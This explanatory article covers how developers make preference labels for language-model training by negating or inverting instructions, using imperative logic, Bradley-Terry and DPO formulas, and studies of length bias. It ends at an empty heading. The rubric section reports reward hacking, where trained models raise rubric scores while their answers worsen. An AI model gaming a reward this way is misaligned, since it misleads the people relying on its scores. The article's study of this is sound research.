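# Making preference labels by negating or inverting instructions

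## How are preference labels normally obtained, and how can they be made without a judge?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use these labels to train language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, after the models have learned to predict text and follow simple instructions. Usually a person or another model reads both responses and picks one. But a label can also follow from how the data was put together, without anyone comparing the responses. If a short answer is better when the user asks for brevity, developers might assume it is worse when the user asks for length, and so get two labels from one comparison. Several methods of making training data use opposites like this, or something similar.

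Preference data consists of *preference pairs*, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Suppose the instruction is "Explain photosynthesis briefly" and there are three responses. Response A is correct and has 40 words, B is correct and has 300, and C is wrong and has 300. A reader who wants what the instruction asks for will choose A over both B and C, and will probably choose B over C. When B is paired with C, B is the chosen response even though it ignores the request for brevity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that "chosen" is relative, so both responses in a pair may be wrong and a model can still learn from the label.

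### Labels from people and from model judges

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they collected human preference labels for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each ranking produces many labels. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so the human standard for assessing labels made without a judge is one on which people often disagree.

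A model can do the contractor's job, which is known as AI feedback. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used it at Anthropic to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers. The judge model read a prompt, two responses and a written principle, then answered a multiple-choice question about which response fitted the principle better. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities that the judge gave to "A" and "B" as its next word. It then swapped the order of the two responses and averaged the results, because models tend to favour one position in a list.

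Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's label costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but biased. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared model judges with human readers on 30 pairs of plain prose and text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five model judges picked the formatted text 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the human readers did. The sample is small, but collecting more labels does not average out this kind of bias. Some projects use both sources. In the first stage of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people supplied "gold" labels and models supplied "silver" ones, for a total of roughly a million pairs.

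### What training does with a pair

Most training on preference pairs starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose that for the prompt "Explain photosynthesis briefly", response A scores 2, B scores 0.5 and C scores −1. Then A beats B with probability $\sigma(1.5)$, about 0.82, and beats C with probability $\sigma(3)$, about 0.95. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

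A *reward model* learns these scores from the pairs. It is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. With the scores above, the pair "A over B" has a loss of about 0.20. Swapping the label raises the loss to about 1.70, and training would then lower A's score and raise B's. During reinforcement learning, the trained reward model scores responses written by the language model, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

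Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, uses the language model's own probabilities as the score. For each response it compares the probability under the model in training, $\pi$, with the probability under a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry formula:

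$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $s(y)$ is the score of response $y$, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference. Each update makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and updates are larger for pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so the content of the rejected response matters a good deal. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, and the rejected one falls further.

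Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how strongly the label affects what a model learns. They took a small Llama model that wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response on average and trained it with DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two. The average rose to 81.1. With the labels reversed it fell to 1.1, and with three headings in both responses it hardly changed. Every response in the training data had fewer headings than the model's original average, so imitation can't explain the rise. The model had learned from the direction of the difference between the paired responses.

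Neither loss contains a term for the source of a label, so a label from a rule of thumb enters the formula in the same way as one from a careful expert. This makes it possible to label preferences without a judge.

### Why anyone would leave the judge out

One reason to make preference labels without a human or model judge is cost. According to Sun and colleagues, Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat relied on more than 1.4 million human preference annotations, which would cost more than $1.4 million at a dollar each. Model judges are cheaper, but Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's annotations for Tülu 3, an open training recipe, still cost about $10,000.

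The other reason is that the judge often has little to go on, because the two responses usually come from one model answering the same prompt twice and tend to be about equally good. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which a user wants help ruining someone's reputation. Both sampled responses went along with the plan, and it's hard to say which was less harmful. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, nonetheless gave them 0.58 and 0.42 chances of being better, a wider margin than in most of its comparisons. Pairs of similar responses are valuable training examples when the labels are right. When the labels are mostly noise, Yang and colleagues argue, it may be better to avoid such pairs and build ones whose responses differ clearly.

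A *manufactured label* is determined by how the data was produced. Geng and colleagues took the prompts from Tülu 3 but replaced the GPT-4o judge with a simple rule that a larger model's response beats a smaller one's. For instance, they paired a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters with one of 1.5 billion. The rule mislabels some pairs, but the trained model matched Tülu 3's average over 11 benchmarks. In a smaller test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and with the labels reversed it fell to 63.2.

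Developers now use this rule to train models. Lambert reports that the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were both trained on pairs of responses from two Qwen models, one with 32 billion parameters and the other with 0.6 billion. But *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes the approach as limited to subjects that the chosen model family has seen in training, and reports that it helps only with DPO.

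Labeling by model size also ignores the instruction. The larger model's response is preferred whether the user asked for a brief explanation or a long one, so the label can't teach what "briefly" means. To teach that, the label has to depend on the instruction or on a quality the developer can name.

### Four ways to make a label from an instruction

The four methods below differ in what they hold still. In the photosynthesis example they work out as follows.

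| Method | Kept fixed | Changed | With photosynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label reversal | Both responses | The instruction, and with it the label | "Briefly" becomes "at length"; B is now chosen and A rejected |
| Contrastive prompts | The underlying request | The quality the prompt asks for, and so the response | A prompt for brevity yields A, a prompt for long-windedness yields B; A is chosen |
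| Instruction relabelling | The response | The instruction | B failed at "briefly"; it succeeds at "Explain photosynthesis in detail" |
| Self-revision | The instruction | The response | The model drafts B, criticises its length and writes A; A is chosen |

*Label reversal* starts from one ordinary label, here A over B. The developer reverses the instruction, in this case by replacing "briefly" with its antonym, and swaps the label to B over A. Sun and colleagues did something similar with written principles. They first had a model judge score pairs of responses against principles such as conciseness. For the training data, they then negated some randomly chosen principles and set the labels to match. Their reward model takes the principles as input along with the response, so it can learn to score the same text high under one principle and low under its negation.

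*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) uses reversed preferences to test whether a reward model takes context into account. GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 samples for it, in which the same two responses appear under two contexts with opposite preferences. A reward model that ignores the context can do no better than chance.

Reversal assumes *symmetry of approval*, meaning that whichever response wins under an instruction loses under its opposite. This can fail when a response is incorrect, as C is. A rightly beats C under "briefly", but reversing the label would make C beat A under "at length", even though a user who wants a long explanation still wants a correct one.

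*Contrastive prompts* are used earlier, when the model writes the responses. Yang and colleagues gave the same model two versions of each prompt, with a note in parentheses asking for, say, a harmless response in one and a harmful response in the other. The first output became the chosen response and the second the rejected one, with no check afterwards. They advise wording the two prompts as similarly as possible so that the responses differ mainly in the intended quality, but the responses may still differ in other ways. For example, a model asked for a long-winded explanation might produce C, and the pair would then differ in correctness as well as length. Lambert describes a milder variant that leaves a requirement out instead of inverting it. To teach a model to begin every sentence of a poem with the letter g, one asks for the poem with and without that requirement and uses the second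 poem as the rejected response to the full request. In the photosynthesis example, the rejected response would come from the prompt "Explain photosynthesis", with no mention of length.

*Instruction relabelling* turns failed responses into usable training examples by rewriting the instruction to fit the response. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea from research on agents that pursue goals, where an attempt that misses its target still shows how to reach the place where it ended up. In the paper, a model answered reasoning questions, and a script checked each answer against the known solution and rewrote the instruction to match the outcome. The method requires knowing how a response turned out, but it does not require a second response for comparison. It produces matched instructions and responses,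 which Zhang and colleagues used for ordinary supervised training. To make a preference pair, someone must also add a response that suits the new instruction less well, as A does under "in detail". Response C is harder to reuse because no change to the requested length makes it a good answer, and an instruction that truly fitted it would have to ask for a mistaken explanation.

*Self-revision* leaves the instruction unchanged and has the model improve its own answer. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. When asked what is harmful about this answer, the model says that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When asked to rewrite the answer, it advises against the plan. Bai and colleagues trained a model directly on such revisions and used a model judge to make preference labels in a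 later stage. Marking the revision as chosen and the draft as rejected removes the need for that judge, but it relies on the critique having found the actual problem. If the draft is C, the model may notice the length and miss the mistake, and the pair will then rank a short wrong explanation above a long wrong one.

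## What is the opposite of an instruction?

To reverse a label, a developer first needs the opposite of the instruction, and most instructions have more than one. The opposite of "be brief" could be to withdraw the instruction ("you need not be brief"), forbid brevity ("do not be brief") or demand the other extreme ("be as long as you can"). These lead to different labels, and withdrawing the instruction often leads to no label at all.

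### Three opposites of "be brief"

Suppose we add a correct, 120-word response D to the photosynthesis responses A (short and correct, 40 words), B (long and correct, 300 words) and C (long and wrong, 300 words). The table shows which response should win in three of the possible pairs.

| Instruction | A or B | D or B | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be brief" | A | D, which comes closer | A |
| "You need not be brief" | No label | No label | A, because C is wrong |
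| "Do not be brief" | B | No label, because both comply | Unclear: C has the right length, A the right content |
| "Be as long as you can" | B | B | Unclear, for the same reason |

Withdrawing the instruction removes the reason to prefer A to B but gives no reason to prefer B. The user may still like one of them better, but only a comparison could show which. If a developer swapped the label anyway, the model would learn to treat permission to write more as a request to write more.

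The instruction "don't be brief" reverses the label on A and B, but not on D and B, because D's 120 words and B's 300 both count as not brief. Only the opposite extreme, "be as long as you can", makes B better than D. But a response of medium length can fail both "be brief" and "be as long as you can", as D does if "brief" means under 50 words.

Logicians describe this difference as one between contradictory and contrary statements. According to the handbook chapter *Negation and Opposition*, two contradictory statements always differ in truth value, while two contrary statements can both be false but can't both be true. "D is brief" and "D is not brief" are contradictories, and "D is brief" and "D is as long as possible" are contraries. In everyday speech, people often state the contradictory when they mean the contrary, so "it isn't good" usually means "it's bad". A person or a model may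 likewise take "do not be brief" as a demand for great length. The same ambiguity affects the negated principles in Sun and colleagues' training data and survey questions that contain a "not".

### Satisfying, violating and avoiding an instruction

Instructions can't be true or false, so the logic of statements doesn't apply to them directly. The philosopher Peter Vranas (2008), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, represents an instruction by a pair of statements. The satisfaction proposition describes the cases in which someone does as instructed, and the violation proposition describes the cases in which someone fails to. For "kiss me" these are "you kiss me" and "you don't kiss me". Similarly, Fine (2018), in *Compliance and Command I*, defines the meaning of an instruction by the actions that comply with it and the actions that contravene it.

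The two propositions can't both be true, but they can both be false. Vranas's example is "if you love me, kiss me". A listener who loves and kisses the speaker satisfies it, and one who loves the speaker but doesn't kiss them violates it. A listener who doesn't love the speaker avoids it, whether or not they kiss the speaker.

Negation swaps satisfaction and violation and leaves avoidance alone. With $S$ for the satisfaction proposition and $V$ for the violation proposition,

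$$\sim\langle S, V\rangle = \langle V, S\rangle$$

The negation of "if you love me, kiss me" is "if you love me, don't kiss me". Neither instruction applies to a listener who doesn't love the speaker.

Conditional instructions are common because we often want what we prescribe to depend on the circumstances, as Fine points out in *Compliance and Command III*. Suppose the user adds "if you mention chlorophyll, define it". Response A never mentions chlorophyll, B mentions and defines it, and C mentions it without defining it. Vranas distinguishes three ways of negating such an instruction, which differ only in how they treat a response like A.

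| Instruction | A (no mention) | B (defined) | C (undefined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "If you mention chlorophyll, define it" | Avoids | Satisfies | Violates |
| Negation: "If you mention chlorophyll, don't define it" | Avoids | Violates | Satisfies |
| Satisfaction negation: "Don't both mention and define chlorophyll" | Satisfies | Violates | Satisfies |
| Violation negation: "Mention chlorophyll and don't define it" | Violates | Violates | Satisfies |

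Vranas treats the plain negation as the basic one, partly because negating an instruction twice gives back the original. The other two don't have this property when the instruction is conditional. Label reversal needs this property too, since reversing a label twice should restore the original label.

The label on B and C reverses under all three negations. Whether the label on A and C reverses under the plain negation depends on how much approval a response deserves for avoiding an instruction. Vranas discusses an argument by the philosopher Michael Dummett that avoidance and satisfaction have the same consequences, because neither makes a person liable to punishment or entitled to a reward. A reader who judged responses this way would find A as good as B under the original instruction, and both better than C. Under the negation, this reader would find A as good as C, and both better than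 B, so reversing the label "A over C" would be a mistake. Reversal works for a reader who ranks avoidance between satisfaction and violation, because that reader ranks the responses B, A, C under the original and C, A, B under the negation.

Vranas replies to Dummett that the distinction is necessary in logic. Without it, "if it rains at noon, close the window at noon" would be the same instruction as "if you don't close the window at noon, let it not rain at noon", because the same events violate both. This is a good reason to count avoidance as a separate outcome, but it doesn't show how a reader would grade avoidance.

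A person can comply with both a conditional instruction and its negation. Vranas imagines an exam with one rule that students who answer questions 1 and 2 must also answer question 3, and another that these students must not answer question 3. A student can comply with both rules by skipping question 1. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Imperatives, Logic of* (2010), Vranas calls such pairs conditionally inconsistent, because they conflict only when the condition holds. Similarly, if an instruction applies only when a response mentions chlorophyll, a model that loses reward only for violations could avoid the penalty by never mentioning it.

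On this account, withdrawing an instruction doesn't negate it. Other philosophers have proposed "you may refrain from kissing me", "I am not asking you to kiss me" and "you have no reason to kiss me" as negations of "kiss me". Vranas argues that each one denies an ordinary statement, such as the statement that the speaker is asking for a kiss. "You need not be brief" also denies a statement of this kind. No response can violate it, so it gives no grounds for labeling A or B as preferred.

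### Negating an instruction with several parts

A user who asks for a brief and polite answer has joined two instructions with "and". On Vranas's definition, a response violates the combined instruction if it violates at least one part. A response that violates an instruction satisfies its negation, so a response that is long, rude or both satisfies the negation of "be brief and polite". Three of the four possible kinds of response therefore satisfy the negation, while only one satisfies the original instruction.

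This makes the negation a poor guide to which response to reject. Suppose a developer wants to pair a brief, polite answer with a worse one. Rejecting a long, polite answer would teach the model about length, rejecting a brief, rude one would teach it about manners, and rejecting a long, rude one would mix the two. All three satisfy the negation, so it gives no reason to pick one. It also doesn't rank them. Someone who wants a brief, polite answer may well prefer a long, polite one to a brief, rude one, but since both satisfy the negation, negating the instruction gives the developer no grounds for reversing that preference.

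Adding requirements makes the problem worse. With $n$ independent yes-or-no requirements, one combination meets them all and the other $2^n - 1$ satisfy the negation. For ten requirements, that is 1,023 combinations out of 1,024. The developer could instead negate each part separately and ask for an answer that is "long and rude", which only one combination satisfies. But a long, polite answer fails both this instruction and the original, so the two are contraries.

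Instructions with "or" behave the opposite way. The negation of "use bullet points or a table" forbids both, so only one of the four combinations satisfies it. An instruction with "every" behaves like a long string of "ands". Lambert gives the example of a poem in which every sentence begins with the letter g. A poem with just one sentence that begins with another letter satisfies the negation, and so does a poem in which no sentence begins with g, but the two poems would make very different rejected responses.

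Vranas deliberately leaves out instructions that rank violations, such as "don't smoke; but if you do, at least smoke in moderation". Preference labels, however, often rank violations. D beats B under "be brief" because it is closer to being brief, but both are too long, so the negation treats them alike. For an instruction with no condition, Vranas's logic therefore supports reversing a label only when one response satisfies the instruction and the other violates it.

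### Clean opposites and open-ended failures

"Under 50 words" is easy to negate. The negation is "at least 50 words", and a script can count them. "Briefly" is less clear, because the same sentence can express different instructions. Vranas's example is "open that window", which may mean "open it now" or "open it sooner or later", and each reading has its own negation. If "briefly" means "in under 50 words", its negation asks for 50 words or more. If it means "no longer than the explanation needs", its negation asks for padding. Response B satisfies the first negation, but it satisfies the second only if some of its 300 words are unnecessary.

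"Be helpful" is harder still, because a response can fail to help in many ways. C is wrong, but a refusal to discuss photosynthesis or a correct explanation of the wrong topic would also be unhelpful, and these responses have little in common. Vranas notices a smaller version of this problem in "don't go straight ahead", which leaves unclear whether it matters which way the listener turns. "Don't be helpful" leaves far more open, and the kind of unhelpful response the developer or the model picks will determine what is learned from the pair.

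### Why checklists list merits more often than faults

Developers face the same difficulty when they write rubrics. A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria that a judge model uses to score a response, and the total can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 12,956 rubric criteria written for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding something undesirable, including factual errors, carried only 8.6%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with human-written rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

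Mahmoud and colleagues say the imbalance arises because faults are hard to list. A rubric can list the facts that should appear, but it can't easily list every way an answer might become misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. In one medical experiment, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. These results are correlational, so they don't prove that the faults missing from the rubric caused the decline.

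Wording a criterion negatively doesn't solve this. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) includes a prompt for adjusting penalty criteria, both those worded as "fails to..." and those that name a bad behaviour directly. But in Mahmoud and colleagues' scoring formula, avoiding a fault earns as much as having a merit of the same weight. A penalty for "fails to mention chlorophyll" is therefore the same as a reward for "mentions chlorophyll". A criterion such as "claims that plants get their food from the soil" is different, because it names a mistake that no list of required contents would reveal.

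The imbalance also affects anyone who makes rejected responses by inverting a rubric. Inverting "mentions chlorophyll" produces an answer that omits chlorophyll, but a false claim about chlorophyll might be a more serious fault. Pairs made this way would mostly teach a model to include more, with little guidance on what to leave out.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) proposed adding a *failure clause* to rubrics. Its method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a response earns a group's points only if it meets all of the group's criteria and doesn't trigger the group's failure clause. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, an answer fails the group on recognising an emergency if it "presents the situation as non-urgent". Other parts of the clauses just restate a requirement in negative form, such as failing an answer for omitting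 a CT scan.

The clauses do change what the reward penalises. When the researchers added a needless high-risk test to 300 medical answers, the ordinary reward rose by 0.3 points, because no criterion forbade it, while the ProRubric reward fell by 5.8. When they grouped the criteria word for word without the clauses, the reward fell by 1.4. The effect after training was smaller. On physician-written criteria held out from training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.8 with ProRubric and 34.5 when the researchers removed sentences with explicit failure wording. The scores varied by a similar amount between training runs, so the clauses may have contributed little.

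*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also argues that the main problem is adding up separate criteria, rather than missing faults, because a model can then make up for a serious omission with easy points. Grouping the existing medical criteria raised the score from 26.0 to 34.9. The untrained model scored 54.1, so neither change came close to recovering what training had lost. In science, grouping alone helped much less, and the wording of the criteria also mattered.

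Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried giving absence-based criteria more weight. The trained model's answers then beat those of the untrained model 8.5% of the time, up from 3.1% with the standard reward. They had more success with a reward called FORK, which requires each sentence to be necessary and factually correct. The model trained with FORK met 42.9% of absence-based criteria, compared with 37.2% under the standard reward and 40.4% before training, and it met almost as many presence-based criteria as under the standard reward. FORK applies one test to every sentence, so nobody has to list every possible fault. Developers could also use this test to make rejected responses in a more controlled way, by adding one false or needless sentence to a good answer. They would then know exactly which fault the label marks.

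## What must be true of approval for a reversed label to be correct?

Someone who prefers response A to response B under "briefly" may prefer B under "at length", or may prefer A either way, depending on how much of A's advantage comes from being short and how much from merits that count in any explanation. The condition derived below is this reference's own analysis, but research on length bias, the tendency of reward models to favour long answers, splits scores in a similar way. *ODIN* (2024) treats the reward for a response as the sum of a quality score and a length score. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the length score by a weight that depends on the prompt, so that length can matter more for some requests. The weight would have to change sign between two opposite instructions.

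### When the label reverses

Let $q(y)$ be the shared quality of a response $y$, meaning everything that makes it better under both instructions, such as being correct or readable. Let $a(y)$ be the amount of the requested attribute, which here is brevity, and let the positive number $w$ be the weight that the reader gives to it. Approval under the instruction ($S_+$) and under its opposite ($S_-$) is then

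$$S_+(y) = q(y) + w\,a(y), \qquad S_-(y) = q(y) - w\,a(y)$$

Write $\Delta q$ for response 1's lead over response 2 in shared quality and $\Delta a$ for its lead in the attribute. Response 1 wins under the instruction if $\Delta q + w\,\Delta a > 0$, and it loses under the opposite if $\Delta q - w\,\Delta a < 0$. So $w\,\Delta a$ has to be greater than $-\Delta q$ and also greater than $\Delta q$, which means

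$$w\,\Delta a > |\Delta q|$$

The winner's weighted lead in the attribute must be larger than the difference in shared quality, whichever response is the better one.

The table applies this to the photosynthesis responses, with $w = 1$. The scores under "briefly" come from the earlier Bradley–Terry example. A and B are both correct, but A has a slightly higher quality score because it is easier to follow.

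| Response | Shared quality $q$ | Brevity $a$ | Score under "briefly" | Score under "at length" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, 40 words) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B (correct, 300 words) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C (wrong, 300 words) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A leads B by 1 in brevity and by 0.5 in quality, so the condition holds. A wins under "briefly" and B wins under "at length", so the reversed label is correct. A also leads C by 1 in brevity, but it leads by 2 in quality. A beats C by 3 points under "briefly" and still by 1 point under "at length", so a reversed label would wrongly mark C, the false explanation, as better.

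The size of the original lead is a poor guide to which labels will reverse. A beats C by twice as much as it beats B, yet only the label on A and B reverses. A developer who tried to reduce noise by keeping only the most clear-cut labels would keep A and C, the pair whose label does not reverse.

If the response that wins under the instruction has worse shared quality, the reversed label is always correct, because the other response has better shared quality and also fits the opposite instruction better. Reversal can go wrong only when the winner's shared quality is at least as good as the other response's.

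### Swapping responses and swapping instructions

The Bradley–Terry formula can make reversal look automatic. Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, swapping the two responses always turns the probability around:

$$P(y_2 \text{ beats } y_1 \mid x) = 1 - P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)$$

If A beats B with probability 0.82, B beats A with probability 0.18. This is true for any scores, but only when the prompt $x$ is the same in both comparisons. The probability under the opposite instruction depends on a different set of scores. With the scores in the table, B beats A under "at length" with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.62, while an exact reversal would give 0.82. C beats A with probability 0.27, while an exact reversal would give 0.95. The reversal is exact only when the two responses have the same shared quality.

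A reward model can even fit the formula when its scores depend little on the prompt. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models on human preferences, then replaced each test prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with an unrelated prompt. The models still scored the same response higher in more than 85% of cases.

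Comparing two instructions for a single response requires a formula of its own, which Cai and colleagues write as

$$P(x \text{ beats } x' \mid y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x',y)\big)$$

Response A scores 2 under "briefly" and 0 under "at length", so it suits "briefly" better with probability $\sigma(2)$, about 0.88. Ordinary preference pairs can't determine this probability, because adding ten points to every score under "briefly" would raise it almost to 1 without changing any comparison between responses.

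Cai and colleagues therefore made separate training data. They took a chosen response, added to its prompt a length limit that the response broke, and labeled the original prompt as the better match. For a rejected response, they added a limit that the response met and labeled the new prompt as the better match. They tested the resulting reward models on pairs in which length did not predict quality. Accuracy rose from 54–61% to 70–73%.

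Symmetry of approval, then, is an assumption about readers that the formula doesn't supply. It requires that

- the two responses are close in shared quality;
- more of the attribute is always better under one instruction and always worse under the other;
- the reader gives the attribute similar weight under both instructions;
- the reader has a real preference under both; and
- the reader is willing to judge by the opposite instruction.

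### Large differences in shared quality

The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it is "supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances", and non-basic otherwise. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* uses this distinction to explain why many preference labels depend on unstated context. A basic judgment is meant to hold in every context, so only a non-basic one can reverse. "A is better than B" is non-basic because it depends on how much the user wants to read, while "A is better than C" is close to basic.

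One way to tell them apart is to hide the instruction and see whether a judge can still guess the label. The same paper did this with Preference Bench, a dataset that pairs each label with a written criterion. Nine models guessed 80% to 95% of the labels correctly without seeing the criterion, and seeing it helped very little. Most of these labels probably reflect shared quality, so replacing a criterion with its opposite would give little reason to reverse them.

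Search engines have a similar problem. *Beyond Content Relevance* (2024) reports that results that already ranked highly tended to stay at the top after the researchers added an instruction. A good match to the query helps a document under almost any instruction, as correctness helps an explanation. The researchers therefore also tested reversed instructions, such as "Please do not answer in Chinese", to see whether a ranking reflected the instruction or just the match.

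Shared quality and the requested attribute can also change together. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates "desirability", which includes correctness and doesn't depend on length, from "information mass", the amount of information in a response, which depends on length. A shorter answer usually contains less information, and some of what is missing may matter to every reader. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured this by telling models that the user preferred short answers. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 478 words to 84. It kept fewer optional items (23%, down from 45%), but also fewer critical ones (70%, down from 88%). DeepSeek V4 Pro's share of critical items fell less, from 96% to 89%.

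The direction of reversal therefore matters. Suppose a 40-word explanation of photosynthesis leaves out sunlight, and scores −1 for quality and 1 for brevity. Under "at length" it scores −2 and loses to B, which scores 0.5. If a developer reversed this label to make one for "briefly", the incomplete explanation would become the chosen response. But it scores 0 under "briefly", so B still wins. If the incomplete explanation had won under "briefly", perhaps because the reader cared more about length, reversing that label for "at length" would have been safe.

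### A preferred amount in the middle

Most readers who ask for a long explanation don't want the longest one possible. A 600-word explanation may beat a 2,000-word one under "briefly" because it is shorter, and under "at length" because 2,000 words is too much.

Suppose the reader's ideal length is 50 words for "briefly" and 700 for "at length", and the reader prefers whichever response is closer to the ideal. The reader will prefer the shorter response whenever the ideal is below the midpoint between the two responses' lengths. The label therefore reverses only if that midpoint is between 50 and 700 words.

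| Lengths compared | Midpoint | Winner under "briefly" (ideal 50) | Winner under "at length" (ideal 700) | Does the label reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 300 words | 170 | 40 | 300 | Yes |
| 600 and 2,000 words | 1,300 | 600 | 600 | No |
| 10 and 40 words | 25 | 40 | 40 | No |

The inequality $w\,\Delta a > |\Delta q|$ still gives the right answer here, provided that $q$ includes the reader's dislike of extreme lengths. Any two sets of scores can be written as $q \pm w\,a$, where $q$ is their average and $w\,a$ is half their difference. If approval is minus the distance from the ideal, the 600-word response scores 1,300 higher than the 2,000-word one in $q$ but only 100 higher in $w\,a$. It is a mistake to treat $a$ as a word count and assume that nothing else about length matters.

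*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports the same mistake in earlier methods for reward models, which assumed that reward changes linearly with length. The paper instead trains a small additional model to learn the curve. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and model judges on answers in several languages, found that both slightly favoured longer answers, but that this preference weakened once the difference in length exceeded 100 words. The paper suggests that some of the longest answers may have contained gibberish. If so, the preference weakened because shared quality dropped, not because the judges disliked length.

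### Different weights under the two instructions

A reader may care a lot about brevity when asking for a short response but only a little about length when asking for a long one. Let $w_+$ be the weight under the instruction and $w_-$ the weight under its opposite. Response 1 wins under the instruction if $w_+\,\Delta a > -\Delta q$ and loses under the opposite if $w_-\,\Delta a > \Delta q$. When the winner also has the better shared quality, of the two weights only $w_-$ affects whether the label reverses, and the original comparison gives no information about it.

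For example, a user on a phone might insist on a short explanation, with a weight of 1, and later ask for one "preferably at length", with a weight of 0.25. Under the later request, A scores $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ and B scores 0.5. A wins both times. The user did want more length the second time, but not enough to outweigh A being easier to follow.

Bu and colleagues found that the weight of length varies between requests. They contrast "Explain to me like I'm five", where they expect users to want detail, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, where a direct answer is enough. *ODIN* discards the length score during reinforcement learning, which amounts to giving length a weight of zero for every prompt. On human comparisons of answers to questions, an ordinary reward model agreed with the human label 62.2% of the time and ODIN's method 57.9%. Letting the weight vary with the prompt raised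 agreement to 63.2%, which is 1 percentage point above the ordinary model and 5.3 points above ODIN's method.

### Ties and indifference

The Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for a tie. Two equal scores give each response a probability of 0.5, but a reader who must choose will pick one. Suppose two correct 300-word explanations are identical except that one opens with a greeting, and a reader who doesn't care picks that one when the instruction is to explain "briefly". Reversing the label for "at length" would mark the response with the greeting as worse. Together, the labels would teach a reward model to favor greetings when the instruction is "briefly" and disfavor them when it is "at length", though the reader had no opinion about them.

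A reader can also be indifferent under just one of the instructions. If the reader notices only differences larger than some threshold $t$, both leads have to exceed it, and the condition becomes

$$w\,\Delta a > |\Delta q| + t$$

With a threshold of 0.6, the reader still prefers A to B under "briefly", where A leads by 1.5. Under "at length", B leads by only 0.5, so the reader sees no difference and the correct label would be a tie.

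Ties are common when judges are allowed to declare them. When Bu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers from trained models, it declared a tie in 30% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) replaces the usual formula with one that includes ties, and analyses how leaving them out distorts the estimated strength of a preference.

Developers can avoid doubtful reversals by checking each one. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) studied reward models that infer a user's preferences from examples of earlier choices. The researchers tested whether reversing labels in the examples changed the model's prediction for a new pair. They first used the dataset's rules to confirm that the original examples implied a clear preference on the new pair, then kept only the label reversals that also reversed this preference. This works because the dataset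 has explicit rules for deriving the correct label, whereas a request to explain photosynthesis "at length" comes with no such rules.

### Judges who reject the opposite instruction

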